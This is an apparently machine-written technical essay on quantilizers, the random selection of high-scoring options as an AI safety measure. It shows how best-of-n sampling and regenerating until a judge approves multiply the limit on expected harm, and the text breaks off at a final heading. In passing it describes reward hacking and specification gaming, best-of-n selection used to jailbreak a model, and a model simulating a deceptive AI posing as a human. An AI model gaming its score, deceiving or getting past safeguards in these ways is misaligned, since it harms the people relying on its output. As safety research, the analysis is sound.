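# Repeated sampling and resampling: how they weaken the safety of random selection

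## What a single random draw guarantees

Random selection among good options is a proposed safety measure for artificial intelligence (AI). The system picks at random from a group of high-scoring options instead of always taking the top one, so a rare and harmful option has only a small chance of selection even if its score is excellent. The best-studied version is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor described in a 2016 workshop paper. Taylor proved a limit on the expected harm from one draw. Most systems draw more than once, and how repetition affects the limit depends on where the limit comes from.

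### Why not take the best option

A score is any measure a system uses to rank its options, such as points in a game, projected profit, or a learned model's estimate of how much people will like an answer. It is nearly always a stand-in for what the designers want, and it can miss harms. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several cases. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners got its points by circling in one place to hit the same boost repeatedly, and did not complete the race. Simulated creatures evolved for walking speed grew large legs and fell over.

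Hard selection on a score finds such errors much more reliably than a casual choice does. Two of the mechanisms that Demski and Garrabrant (2019) distinguish in *Embedded Agency* matter here. First, if the score equals the true value plus some noise, the top-scoring option has probably had lucky noise, so it will disappoint on average. For example, a basketball team drafted on height alone will play less well than the general link between height and ability suggests. The second mechanism is more dangerous. A score may track true value closely among ordinary options but not among extreme ones, and weak selection never reaches those extremes, so tests under weak selection give no warning. Recent work on language models describes the same pattern, known as *reward hacking*. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that a high score goes with real quality early in training.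 According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), keeping the top-scored of several outputs is vulnerable when the scoring model is accurate only on typical outputs.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example. A model has three possible answers to a prompt, and it gives the first and second 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A score that mixes acceptability with an irrelevant feature, which is strong in the third answer, rates them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The score ranks the two common answers correctly, so it looks informative in ordinary use. But a system that always picks the highest-scoring answer gives the third every time, even though it is the worst.

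With the same numbers, suppose the system draws at random from the top 10% of the model's output. The third answer, which is the bad one, fills two of those ten percentage points, and the first answer fills the other eight. The bad answer therefore appears one time in five, and average acceptability is 0.80, compared with 0.74 for the model without selection and 0.40 for the maximizer. If the system draws from the top half instead, the bad answer appears 4% of the time and average acceptability rises to 0.88. In this example, milder selection gives higher acceptability but a lower score.

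### The quantilizer and its bound

The *base distribution* is the trusted distribution of options that the selector starts from, such as all the actions open to a person, weighted by how likely a careful person is to take each. *Cost* is harm that the score does not measure, and it is never negative. A *q-quantilizer* ranks options by score and draws one at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, keeping the options' relative probabilities. With q = 1 it reproduces the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximizer limited to options the base distribution can produce. An option's *density ratio* is its probability under the selection procedure divided by its probability under the base distribution.

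In the two-line proof, B(a) is the base probability of option a, Q(a) is its probability under the q-quantilizer, and E is the average over the distribution in its subscript.

Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q, for every option a

E_Q[cost] = Σ Q(a)·cost(a) ≤ Σ (B(a)/q)·cost(a) = (1/q)·E_B[cost]

The first line holds because the options in the top fraction have a total base probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each probability by q to make them add up to one. Options below the cut get zero. If an option straddles the cut, only the part inside counts, as with the first answer above, which had only 8 of its 49 points inside the top 10%. The second line multiplies by cost and adds up the results. It requires only that cost is never negative, so it holds for harms that nobody has thought of. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the bound as at most 10 times the base distribution's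 expected cost for a 0.1-quantilizer and at most 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

Suppose a planning assistant's base distribution is the range of plans that careful planners would write, and one such plan in a million is harmful in a way the score does not reflect. The assistant ranks plans by score and draws one at random from the top 10%, so q is 0.1. If the cost is 1 for a harmful plan and 0 for any other, the expected cost is the probability of harm. No plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the probability that the one draw is harmful is at most 1 in 100,000.

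One in 100,000 is an upper bound, reached when all the harmful plans score in the top 10%. If harm has nothing to do with the score, the probability stays at one in a million, and if no harmful plan scores in the top 10%, it is zero. The designer can rely on the bound without knowing which case holds. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes this as a contest with an adversary who may make any outcome as bad as he likes, provided that the average under ordinary conditions stays tolerable. The adversary can easily make the result very bad if the selector aims at one improbable outcome, but not if it spreads its choice across outcomes in proportion to their base probabilities.

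The bound also gives a value of q for a given tolerable risk. Demski and Garrabrant divide the base distribution's average error by the tolerable risk and use the result as q, the top fraction to sample from. If the chance of harm under the base distribution is one in a million and the tolerable risk is one in 100,000, the planning assistant may sample from the top 10%. If the tolerable risk is one in 10,000, it may sample from the top 1%.

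The cost bound alone is a weak reason to use a quantilizer, because a system that ignores the score has an even lower ceiling on cost. But Taylor also showed that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected score of all selection rules whose expected cost stays within 1/q times the base cost for every possible cost function. If a rule gives some option more than 1/q times its base probability, its expected cost exceeds the limit under a cost function that puts all the harm on that option. So a rule that respects the limit for every cost function must keep every density ratio at or below 1/q. Under that cap, a rule gets the highest average score by giving the best option as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out. The resulting distribution is the q-quantilizer.

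Carey points out that a rival method has no bound on its expected harm if it gives any probability to an option the base distribution never produces, because that option could be arbitrarily harmful without affecting the base distribution's average harm. Many published algorithms choose the single option that maximizes a weighted sum of score and similarity to human behaviour. When options form a continuum, each one has base probability zero, so these algorithms have no bound, however heavily they weight similarity.

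### Thresholds instead of percentages

A satisficer accepts any plan that passes a threshold, such as saving 5% of the budget. A satisficer with no other safeguards offers little protection. In Arbital's example, an AI system must paint one car pink, and any policy with at least a 0.95 probability of success is acceptable. That includes policies that take extreme measures to reach a probability of 0.99999999, as well as building a maximizer to do the job.

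A *random satisficer* draws at random, in base proportions, from all the options whose score passes the threshold. If these options make up a share s of the base distribution, each has a density ratio of exactly 1/s, the second line of the proof goes through unchanged, and the expected cost is at most 1/s times the base cost. A random satisficer is therefore a quantilizer with q = s, but the designer picks the threshold, not the share, and may never find out what the share is. If one plan in ten passes the planning assistant's threshold, the earlier figure of one in 100,000 applies. If someone raises the threshold until only one plan in 10,000 passes, the limit on harm rises to one in 100, even though the only visible change is to a number that looks like a quality standard.

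The bound depends on drawing plans in base proportions. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes quantilization as a kind of satisficing in which every feasible result above some threshold gets positive probability. That description is accurate but omits the proportions, and positive probability alone is not enough for the bound. A rule could give every acceptable plan a positive probability and still put 99% on the strangest one.

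*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2017) analyzes a case with a uniform base distribution. The agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks uniformly at random among the states whose observed reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches a threshold, and stays there. A few states are corrupt: their observed reward is high, but their true reward may be zero. If 0.1% of states are corrupt and the threshold is about 0.97, the agent's average shortfall from the best policy is at most 0.06. Under the same conditions, agents that maximize observed reward can lose nearly all the available reward. The proof uses the 1/q bound again. It assumes that at least 3.2% of all states reach the threshold, so the chance of landing in a corrupt one is at most 0.1% divided by 3.2%, or about 3%. The rest of the shortfall comes from accepting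 rewards as low as 0.97.

They also show that other kinds of randomness do not do as well. In their counterexample, one action leads to an honest state with a reward just below 1, and every other action leads to a single corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Two standard ways of randomizing a learning agent's choices are soft-max, which favours actions in proportion to how valuable they look, and ε-greedy, which takes the best-looking action apart from occasional random ones. With many actions available, both end up in the corrupt state almost all the time. The random satisficer chooses uniformly between the two states, so it loses only about half the available true reward. Soft-max and ε-greedy do worse because they randomize over actions, and nearly all actions lead to the corrupt state, so even a uniform choice among them would usually end there. The choice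 of base distribution therefore determines most of the outcome before any selection happens.

### Selection measured in bits

Keeping the top fraction q of the options applies log2(1/q) bits of selection. Keeping the better half is one bit, the best quarter is two, the top 10% is about 3.3, and the top 1% is about 6.6. Each additional bit halves the fraction kept and doubles the upper bound on expected harm.

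In the planning example, an event with probability one in a million has 19.9 bits of rarity. Selection of 3.3 bits can remove at most 3.3 of them, leaving at least 16.6 bits, or a probability of at most one in 100,000. Once selection from all sources totals 19.9 bits, the bound allows the harm to be certain.

KL divergence measures how far a procedure's outputs have moved from the base distribution on average. For a quantilizer, it equals the count above when the cut falls cleanly between options, because every surviving option then has the same density ratio and the average and maximum log ratios are both log2(1/q) bits. Other procedures can have a small KL divergence but a large density ratio on a few options, and the proof above depends on the maximum ratio.

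### What the proof assumes

The bound covers one draw, and Taylor warned that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Even a single draw, however, may select a plan that hands the work to another system. MIRI argues that a quantilizer has some protection against this that a satisficer lacks, because delegating to a maximizer is a bizarre act under a sensible base distribution and stays unlikely after selection. Demski and Garrabrant are less hopeful and see no special reason for a quantilizing agent to preserve the method when it improves itself or builds successors. Both points seem right. The cap on the density ratio applies to "build a maximizer" as it does to any other option, but it does nothing to discourage that option if the base distribution makes it common.

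The base distribution must also have a low expected cost, because the theorem's bound is a multiple of that cost. If one plan in a hundred were harmful, a draw from the top 10% could be harmful one time in ten. Demski and Garrabrant ask where trusted distributions would come from and how to estimate their average error, and they have no answer to either question. They add that lowering q will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

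The last assumption is that cost is never negative, so an option may be worse than its score suggests but never better. Carey examined what happens without this assumption. He splits true performance into the explicit score and a hidden part, and requires only that the hidden part averages no worse than −k under the base distribution. If the hidden part can never be positive, the quantilizer's expected performance is at least its expected score minus k/q, which is Taylor's bound in other notation. If hidden benefits of up to c are possible, the guarantee drops by a further c(1−q)/q, which for the top 10% is nine times c. It drops because hidden benefits on many options can offset large hidden harms on a few in the base average, and selection may then keep the harmful options and drop the beneficial ones.

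If neither hidden benefits nor hidden harms have a limit, the bound disappears. Suppose one base plan in a thousand has a hidden benefit of 1,000 units and another one in a thousand has a hidden harm of 1,000. The base average is zero, so the distribution looks safe. If the harmful plan lies in the top 10% and the beneficial one does not, the draw has an expected loss of 10 units. Multiplying both effects by a million multiplies the loss by a million, while the base average stays at zero. Carey proves that in this setting only exact imitation of the base distribution keeps any guarantee. If hidden harms have a limit but hidden benefits do not, quantilization still has a bound, but either plain maximization or plain imitation has a better one, depending on the numbers. The quantilizer is therefore the right choice for tasks where the score can overestimate an option's value but not underestimate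 it. MIRI's announcement notes a related weakness in scenarios where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

The proof also describes an exact quantilizer, which working systems only approximate. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate the best-scoring human demonstrations in three simulated tasks. In all three, they beat the agents that maximized the faulty score. Compared with plain imitation, the 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better in Hopper, a task about moving a one-legged robot forward, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. Only Video Pinball met the condition that hidden reward is never positive, so the theoretical guarantee did not cover Hopper, where the method did best. The experiments used five random seeds per method and, for pinball, 380 recorded games, of which the top 1% is about four,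 so they cannot show whether the weaker results came from quantilization itself or from too little data. They do suggest that anyone who cites the theorem to claim a system is safe should also show how closely the system's actual distribution matches the one in the proof.

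## Picking one output from several draws

A planning assistant that draws one plan from the top 10% is at most ten times as likely as a careful planner to produce any given plan, including a harmful one. Often, though, the assistant will draw twenty plans, and a manager or a second scoring program will pick one to carry out. The chosen plan does not have the same guarantee as a single draw, even though all twenty come from the same quantilizer, because picking one is a further round of selection that can favour a harmful plan.

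### The limit grows with the number of draws

Let Q(a) be the probability that one draw from the q-quantilizer gives option a, and let P(a) be the probability that a is the final output when one of n draws is chosen. The final output can be a only if at least one draw gave a, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the n separate probabilities, so P(a) ≤ nQ(a).

P(a) ≤ Pr(a is among the n draws) ≤ n·Q(a) ≤ (n/q)·B(a)

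E_P[cost] ≤ (n/q)·E_B[cost]

The second line follows as in the proof for one draw. The guarantee is therefore the same as for a single draw from a (q/n)-quantilizer. With q = 0.1 and n = 20, the density ratio can reach 200, as it can for one draw from the top 0.5%. If one base plan in a million is harmful, the chosen plan is harmful at most one time in 5,000, compared with at most one in 100,000 for a single draw with q = 0.1.

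The derivation holds for any way of choosing, whether by taste, by vote or by a program's ranking. The draws need not be independent, because the sum is an upper limit even when the twenty plans resemble one another. But each draw, taken alone, must have the quantilizer's distribution, and it won't if the assistant reads the earlier plans and tries to improve on them as it writes each new one. The output must also be one of the draws, unaltered. If the manager joins the staffing section of one plan to the budget of another, the result may be a plan that the base distribution would never produce, and then no multiple of the base cost limits its harm.

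How close the real risk comes to the limit depends on the judge. Let h be the probability that a single draw is harmful, here at most one in 100,000, and suppose the draws are independent. If the judge's preferences are unrelated to harm, the probability of a harmful output stays at h. A judge who recognizes and avoids harm will output a harmful plan only if all twenty are harmful, which almost never happens. But what makes a plan harmful may also make it attractive, as when its savings depend on skipping safety checks. A judge who picks a harmful plan whenever one appears has a probability of harm of 1 − (1 − h)^20, which is almost exactly one in 5,000 when h is one in 100,000. An attacker can deliberately choose this way. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that keeping the best of n outputs under an adversarial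 score can effectively jailbreak a model, or get past its safeguards.

n is the number of draws that could have become the output, including those the final judge never sees. If the manager sees five plans, and the software produced each by drawing four and keeping the best, n is 20. The quantilizer applies 3.3 bits of selection, the software 2 and the manager 2.3, for a total of 7.6. A one-in-a-million harm has 19.9 bits of rarity, so 12.3 bits remain, or about one in 5,000 again.

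With twenty draws, no choice of q restores the original limit of one in 100,000. That would require n/q to be at most 10, so q would have to be at least 2, but q is a fraction and cannot exceed 1. Even twenty draws from the base distribution allow a harmful output one time in 50,000.

### When the judge uses the quantilizer's own score

If the judge keeps the draw with the highest score, q and n determine the whole output distribution. Let t be an option's position from the top of the base distribution, so t = 0.03 means that 3% of the base distribution scores higher. Assume for now that there are so many options that each has negligible probability. A draw from the q-quantilizer then has a position spread evenly between 0 and q, and the judge keeps the smallest of n positions. On average, n random points divide an interval into n + 1 equal gaps, so the smallest position averages q/(n+1).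 With q = 0.1 and n = 20, the output is on average 0.48% from the top.

For an option at position t to win, one of the n draws must land on it and the other n − 1 must all rank lower, each with probability 1 − t/q. The density ratio is therefore

(n/q)·(1 − t/q)^(n−1), for t between 0 and q.

It reaches the full n/q only at the very top and falls to zero at the quantilizer's cut. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over the outputs. Let v = 1 − t/q, the share of the quantilizer's outputs that the winner beats. Since v is the largest of n evenly spread random numbers, the average of log v is −1/n, and so

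KL = log(1/q) + log n + (n−1)·E[log v] = log(1/q) + log n − (n−1)/n.

For the planning assistant this is 2.30 + 3.00 − 0.95 = 4.35 nats, compared with 2.30 nats for one draw. (A nat is the unit that natural logarithms give, about 1.44 bits.)

The KL formula also holds for a judge who ranks consistently by something other than the score, because every option the quantilizer can produce has the same ratio of 1/q. The formula for average position does not hold for such a judge. If the manager's taste is unrelated to the score, the chosen plan averages 5% from the top by score, no better than a single draw. The limit on its harm is still 200 times the base cost.

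The KL divergence alone is a poor guide to that limit. A true quantilizer with a KL divergence of 4.35 nats has a density ratio of about 77 on every option it keeps, so treating best-of-20 as that quantilizer underestimates the limit by a factor of 2.6. If only the KL divergence is known, much worse outcomes are possible. Suppose a harm has a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution. A procedure with a divergence of 4.35 nats could produce that harm about 36% of the time by shifting probability only toward the harmful plans. The limit of n/q rules this out because it applies to each option separately.

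### Exact results for language models

The outputs of a language model are separate pieces of text, and some are quite likely, so the formulas for a continuous range of options are only approximate. Beirami and colleagues derive the exact probabilities for best-of-n, assuming finitely many outputs and no tied scores. Let F(y) be the probability that one ordinary output scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of n outputs scores no higher than y only if all n do, so

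P(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as the model does. It returns y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, which equals the model's probability of y, F(y) − F⁻(y), multiplied by a sum of n terms that are each at most 1.

The table applies the formula to the earlier example of three answers, in which a flawed score ranks the rarest and worst one highest.

| Draws from the model | Chance of the worst answer | Cap (n × 2%) | Average acceptability |
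|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 7.8% | 8% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 20% | 0.81 |
| 20 | 33.2% | 40% | 0.73 |
| 100 | 86.7% | none | 0.47 |

With up to four draws, the gain from avoiding the second answer outweighs the extra risk of the worst one. After that, acceptability falls, and with twenty draws the system does slightly worse than the model without selection. The average score rises at every step, so someone who monitors only the score would miss this decline.

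Many earlier papers treated log n − (n−1)/n as the exact KL divergence between best-of-n and the model. Beirami and colleagues show that for discrete outputs it is only an upper bound. For a model with two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. They also show that the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. With twenty draws and no output with a probability above one in a million, the error is below 0.001 nats. The error is much larger for questions with one dominant answer. For example, a model asked for the capital of France gives nearly the same reply each time, so the formula is too high at around twenty draws.

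They prove a similar limit for the win rate, which is the chance that the selected output scores higher than one ordinary output, with ties counted as half. The win rate is at most n/(n+1). It is also the average share of ordinary outputs that the selected one beats, so the output that best-of-n selects from a language model is on average at least a fraction 1/(n+1) from the top. The position formula above is therefore the best case.

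Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, treat the outputs as continuous, which makes both the KL formula and the win rate of n/(n+1) exact. They consider this simplification mild because a model usually has a vast number of possible responses, each with a low probability. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, extends the KL upper bound to infinitely many outputs and, under a technical condition, to tied scores. He also bounds the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that can give extra weight to large density ratios. As that weight increases, his bound approaches log n, the logarithm of the cap.

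All these results assume that the draws come from the model itself. If they come from a quantilizer built on the model, the same theorems apply to the step from the quantilizer to the chosen output, and the quantilizer adds at most log(1/q). The combined formula is then also an upper bound, so it can overstate the drift from the base distribution but not understate it.

### Best-of-n as an approximate quantilizer

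Drawing n outputs and keeping the best is much simpler than finding the top 1/n of a distribution, so people often use best-of-n in place of a quantilizer with q = 1/n. Both methods cap the density ratio at n, but best-of-n can produce outputs that the quantilizer never would. A 0.1-quantilizer only produces outputs in the top 10%, while best-of-10 falls below that whenever all ten draws miss the top 10%, which happens with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. As n grows, the share of best-of-n outputs outside the top 1/n approaches 37%.

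Some intermediate procedures have the same cap. The table compares four procedures that make any option at most ten times as likely as it was before, assuming the judge uses the quantilizer's score.

| Procedure | Average position from the top | Outputs below the top 10% | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw from the top 10% | 5.0% | 0% | 2.30 |
| Best of 2 from the top 20% | 6.7% | 25% | 1.80 |
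| Best of 5 from the top half | 8.3% | 33% | 1.50 |
| Best of 10 from the base distribution | 9.1% | 35% | 1.40 |

The true quantilizer gets the best position, as Taylor's optimality theorem implies. A designer who wants higher scores for a given cap should therefore use a smaller q and a single draw. Several draws make sense when the judge has information that the score doesn't reflect.

Which procedure is safer depends on where the harmful plans rank. If one plan in a million is harmful and all the harmful plans rank at the very top, both the 0.1-quantilizer and best-of-10 produce one about ten times in a million. If the harmful plans are spread evenly over the top 10%, the quantilizer still produces one ten times in a million, but best-of-10 does so 6.5 times in a million. If they rank just below the top 10%, the quantilizer never produces one, while best-of-10 does so nearly four times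 in a million.

Researchers who judge methods by KL divergence rank them in the opposite order. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with a procedure that keeps drawing until an output reaches a score threshold. If a share w of ordinary outputs reaches the threshold, this procedure is a w-quantilizer. It has a KL divergence of log(1/w) and a win rate of 1 − w/2, and it takes 1/w draws on average. They find that best-of-n has a higher win rate at the same KL divergence. Gui and colleagues calculate that best-of-n comes within one percentage point of the highest win rate any method can reach at that divergence.

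The advantage disappears when the concern is rare harm that the score doesn't measure. Best-of-10 has a KL divergence of 1.40 nats and a win rate of 91%. A quantilizer with the same divergence keeps about the top 25% and has a win rate of 88%. It makes no option more than about 4.1 times as likely, while best-of-10 can make one ten times as likely. Best-of-10 has a win rate three points higher, but its limit on harm is almost two and a half times as high. Gui and colleagues warn that methods with the same KL divergence can behave very differently and that the divergence is hard to estimate from a finite sample.

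A system can get closer to a true quantilizer by drawing more outputs and choosing at random among the best few. Suppose it draws n outputs from the base distribution and picks one at random from the k highest-scoring. Each of those k has a 1/k chance of being picked, so the cap is n/k. With 100 draws and a random choice among the best ten, the cap is 10, the same as for best-of-10, but only about 12% of outputs fall below the top 10% of the base distribution, and the average position is 5.4% from the top. The extra draws improve the result without weakening the guarantee, provided that the last step really is random. If a person picks a favourite from the ten, the cap rises to 100.

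### Does selection add anything to a generative model?

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, ideally of what good people do, but nobody can write that distribution down. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) considers using a generative model trained on human text instead. The user prompts the model to describe how a good person would accomplish a task, samples it 1/q times, and keeps the highest-ranked answer. Jermyn concludes that this adds little, because any gain in power over the plain model comes with a matching loss of safety.

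Jermyn starts with a single sample, where the model does what a random good person would do. Such a system is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve open problems in quantum chemistry, because both are improbable under the base distribution. Prompting for an extremely capable person instead raises the output to the level of the best human performance, but it also raises the odds of a bad outcome. His example is a biologist who invents a very beneficial technology that happens to make engineered pandemics more likely.

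Picking the best of more samples moves the output further from what the model usually writes. The best of many answers may be what an extremely capable living biologist would write on the best day of his life, or it may match the work of a biologist more capable than any who is likely to exist. It may also be what a deceptive AI would write while pretending to be a human biologist. Jermyn therefore sees two dangers, that the simulated people become more powerful and that the model becomes more likely to simulate something that is not a person. He says he does not know how to avoid the second. He leaves open whether targeted impact, a variant in Taylor's paper, escapes the trade-off, because he could not follow the argument for it.

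He also doubts that the method can compete. Keeping the best of n samples applies about log2(n) bits of selection, so each further bit doubles the compute needed, and ten bits take about a thousand samples. A larger model trained for longer may achieve the same improvement with less compute.

A theorem of Mroueh supports the claim about diminishing gains. If extreme scores are no more common among ordinary outputs than they would be on a bell curve with standard deviation σ, best-of-n raises the average score by at most σ·√(2(log n − (n−1)/n)). This is about 1.7σ for ten draws and 3.4σ for a thousand. Going from ten draws to a thousand therefore roughly doubles the maximum gain but multiplies the limit on harm by a hundred.

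A commenter on Jermyn's post replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that are not generative models, when the training distribution is safe and the task does not need heavy filtering. In the commenter's view, they were never meant to make generative models safer. The commenter expected the statistical trade-off between filtering and safety to matter fairly little compared with the dangers of an unsafe training distribution.

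The limit (n/q)·E_B[cost] helps show how far the commenter is right. An error in the base rate and an increase in n multiply the limit in the same way, but they tend to differ in size. Best-of-20 multiplies it by 20, a number the operator knows. If the designer believed the base rate of harm was one in a million and it is really one in a thousand, the limit is wrong by a factor of a thousand, and nothing in the selection procedure reveals the error. The commenter is right that the base distribution matters more for small numbers of draws from a model that nobody has checked carefully, but Jermyn's trade-off becomes the larger concern with thousands of draws from a well-tested model.

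The prompt can also weaken the limit on harm. RyanCarey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, a page of brief forum notes, describes models such as GPT-3 as quantilizers with a very low q, equal to the probability that a human would write the given prompt. On that view, a prompt that appears once in a billion human texts allows a density ratio of a billion, so a one-in-a-million harm has no useful limit even with one draw. This calculation takes all human text as the trusted distribution. Someone who has tested the model's answers to that kind of prompt can use those answers as the base distribution instead, and the prompt then adds nothing to the density ratio. But the test has to cover the prompts actually in use, since a low rate of harm in ordinary human writing does not imply a low rate when the prompt asks for an extremely capable biologist.

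The commenter thought the extra computation could be avoided by training a second model on the filtered outputs. Gui and colleagues developed a method like this, which trains a model to imitate the best-of-n distribution so that a single draw is enough. This avoids the extra computation but still weakens the guarantee. A model that exactly imitates best-of-8 can make an output up to eight times as likely as the original model did, even though someone counting draws during use would see only one. If a user then keeps the best of eight outputs from the trained model, an output can be up to 64 times as likely as under the original. If the imitation is inexact, there may be no limit, because the trained model can give a noticeable probability to outputs that the original almost never produced.

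Another commenter suggested training the model on its own outputs, so that its estimate of what a fairly good biologist produces gradually improves. Jermyn answered that there could still be a continuous path from a median human to a very dangerous model. The caps give a reason to share his doubt. Suppose each round keeps the top 5% of outputs and the model then learns to reproduce only those. Each round can multiply the density ratio by 20, so after five rounds it can reach 3.2 million, and the bound no longer rules out a one-in-a-million harm becoming certain. Mixing the new outputs with the original data would slow the drift.

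## Drawing again until someone is satisfied

The limit of n/q assumes that somebody knows n, but a manager with a regenerate button usually doesn't. She keeps asking for new plans until one suits her, which may happen on the second draw or the fortieth. The calculation then has to use how picky she is in place of n.

### The output is a draw conditional on acceptance

As before, Q(a) is the probability that one draw from the quantilizer gives option a. Let A(a) be the probability that the judge accepts a when it comes up. The acceptance rate p is the probability that she accepts a single draw, so it equals the sum of Q(a)·A(a) over all options. Assume for now that the draws are independent and that her standard stays the same. She ends with option a at draw k if she rejects the first k − 1 draws and then both receives and accepts a, which has probability (1 − p)^(k−1)·Q(a)·A(a). Adding this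 up over every k gives

P(a) = Q(a)·A(a)/p.

By Bayes' rule, the right-hand side is the probability that a draw is *a*, given that the judge accepts it. A person who keeps regenerating until she approves is therefore sampling from the selector's distribution conditioned on her approval. If she always gives the same verdict on the same plan, the result is a random satisficer whose threshold is her approval.

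The formula no longer contains the draw number k, so a plan that the manager accepts on the first draw has the same distribution as one that she accepts on the fortieth. She therefore cannot claim the single-draw guarantee even if she accepts the first plan. The formula also applies when users reject outputs without asking for new ones. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) cites a deployment at ZoomInfo, where developers accepted about a third of the suggestions from the coding assistant Copilot. At that rate, a given flaw can be up to about three times as common in the accepted code as in the suggestions.

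### How pickiness raises the limit

A(a) is at most 1, so no option becomes more than 1/p times as likely as in one draw, or 1/(pq) times as likely as under the base distribution. If the manager accepts one plan in 50 from the top-10% quantilizer, a plan can become up to 50 × 10 = 500 times as likely as under the base distribution. A harm with a base rate of one in a million can then occur in up to one in 2,000 accepted plans.

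A cap on the number of draws can lower this limit. Let N be the number of draws the judge makes, up to a maximum of n. She decides whether to draw again by looking only at the earlier draws, so each draw she makes still gives a with probability Q(a). Option a therefore turns up Q(a)·E[N] times on average, where E[N] is the average number of draws per request, and the probability that it becomes the output is at most this average.

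P(a) ≤ Q(a)·E[N]

E[N] = 1 + (1−p) + … + (1−p)^(n−1) = (1 − (1−p)^n)/p ≤ min(n, 1/p)

E_P[cost] ≤ (min(n, 1/p)/q)·E_B[cost]

The sum is at most n because each of its n terms is at most 1. It is also at most 1/p, as the fraction shows. The table gives values from the last line for the planning assistant, with q = 0.1 and a base rate of harm of one in a million.

| Acceptance rate | Average draws without a cap | Limit on harm without a cap | Limit with at most 20 draws |
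|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 50 | 50 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | none | 1 in 5,000 |

In the last row, a harmful output can be certain. Even if only one quantilizer draw in 100,000 is harmful, a judge who accepts only harmful outputs and never gives up will eventually get one. Few people would read 100,000 plans, so limited patience acts as an informal cap on the number of draws. The cap is looser for slogans or pictures, which are quicker to judge than long documents.

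The first line of the derivation holds even if the judge's standard changes, as when she grows less demanding as she tires, or runs out of draws and goes back to the least bad plan she has seen. An operator with complete records can therefore use the average number of draws per request and does not need p.

A cap protects less than it seems to if people can start again. With an acceptance rate of one in 50 and a cap of 20, about two requests in three end without an acceptable plan, and at most about one request in 6,000 produces a harmful one. Among requests that end in acceptance, the figure is still one in 2,000, because the formula for accepted plans does not contain n. If the manager files the same request again each morning until a plan is accepted, she is back to drawing without a cap.

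### When drawing again helps and when it hurts

The factor 1/p applies in the worst case, when the judge accepts every harmful option drawn. *Embedded Agency* compares a single random choice to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is very likely safe. Putting apples back until one has an unusually strong smell makes ending up with the rotten one much more likely, while putting back any apple with a brown spot is safer than taking the first one drawn.

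By Bayes' rule, the odds that an accepted output is bad equal the odds for a single draw multiplied by the ratio of the judge's acceptance rate for bad draws to her acceptance rate for good ones. Suppose one draw in 1,000 is bad, and the judge accepts half of the bad draws but only 1% of the good ones. Out of 100,000 draws, she accepts 50 of the 100 bad ones and 999 of the 99,900 good ones. Bad outputs therefore make up 50 of the 1,049 she accepts, or 4.8%, compared with 0.1% of what the system produced.

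| Judge | Accepts bad draws | Accepts good draws | Average draws | Bad share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attracted to the harm | 50% | 1% | 95 | 4.8% |
| Attracted, but easily pleased | 50% | 25% | 4 | 0.2% |
| Indifferent to the harm | 1% | 1% | 100 | 0.1% |
| Wary of the harm | 0.1% | 1% | 100 | 0.01% |

The attracted, indifferent and wary judges in the table draw almost equally often, yet the bad share of what they accept differs by a factor of nearly 500. The number of draws limits the damage that selection can do, but does not determine whether selection raises or lowers the bad share.

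Whether redrawing makes a harmful output more or less likely depends on what the judge can see when she decides, and on whether the thing that makes an output bad also makes it attractive. A manager who keeps drawing will reject a plan that leaves out a whole department, because the gap is obvious. If a plan saves money by skipping safety checks, she will see the saving but probably not the missing checks. The same judge can be wary of one harm and attracted to another, so each kind of harm needs its own ratio.

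A test can estimate the ratio without waiting for rare harms to occur. The tester mixes 40 plans known to be harmful with 400 ordinary ones, removes the labels and asks the judge which she would accept. If she accepts 20 of the harmful plans (50%) and 4 of the ordinary ones (1%), the ratio is 50. When the judge is picky, a reassuring result is weak evidence. If she accepts none of the 40 harmful plans, her true acceptance rate for such plans could still be about 7%, seven times her rate for ordinary ones. The test also covers only harms that somebody has thought of, so 1/p remains the only safe figure for the others.

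### What people accept

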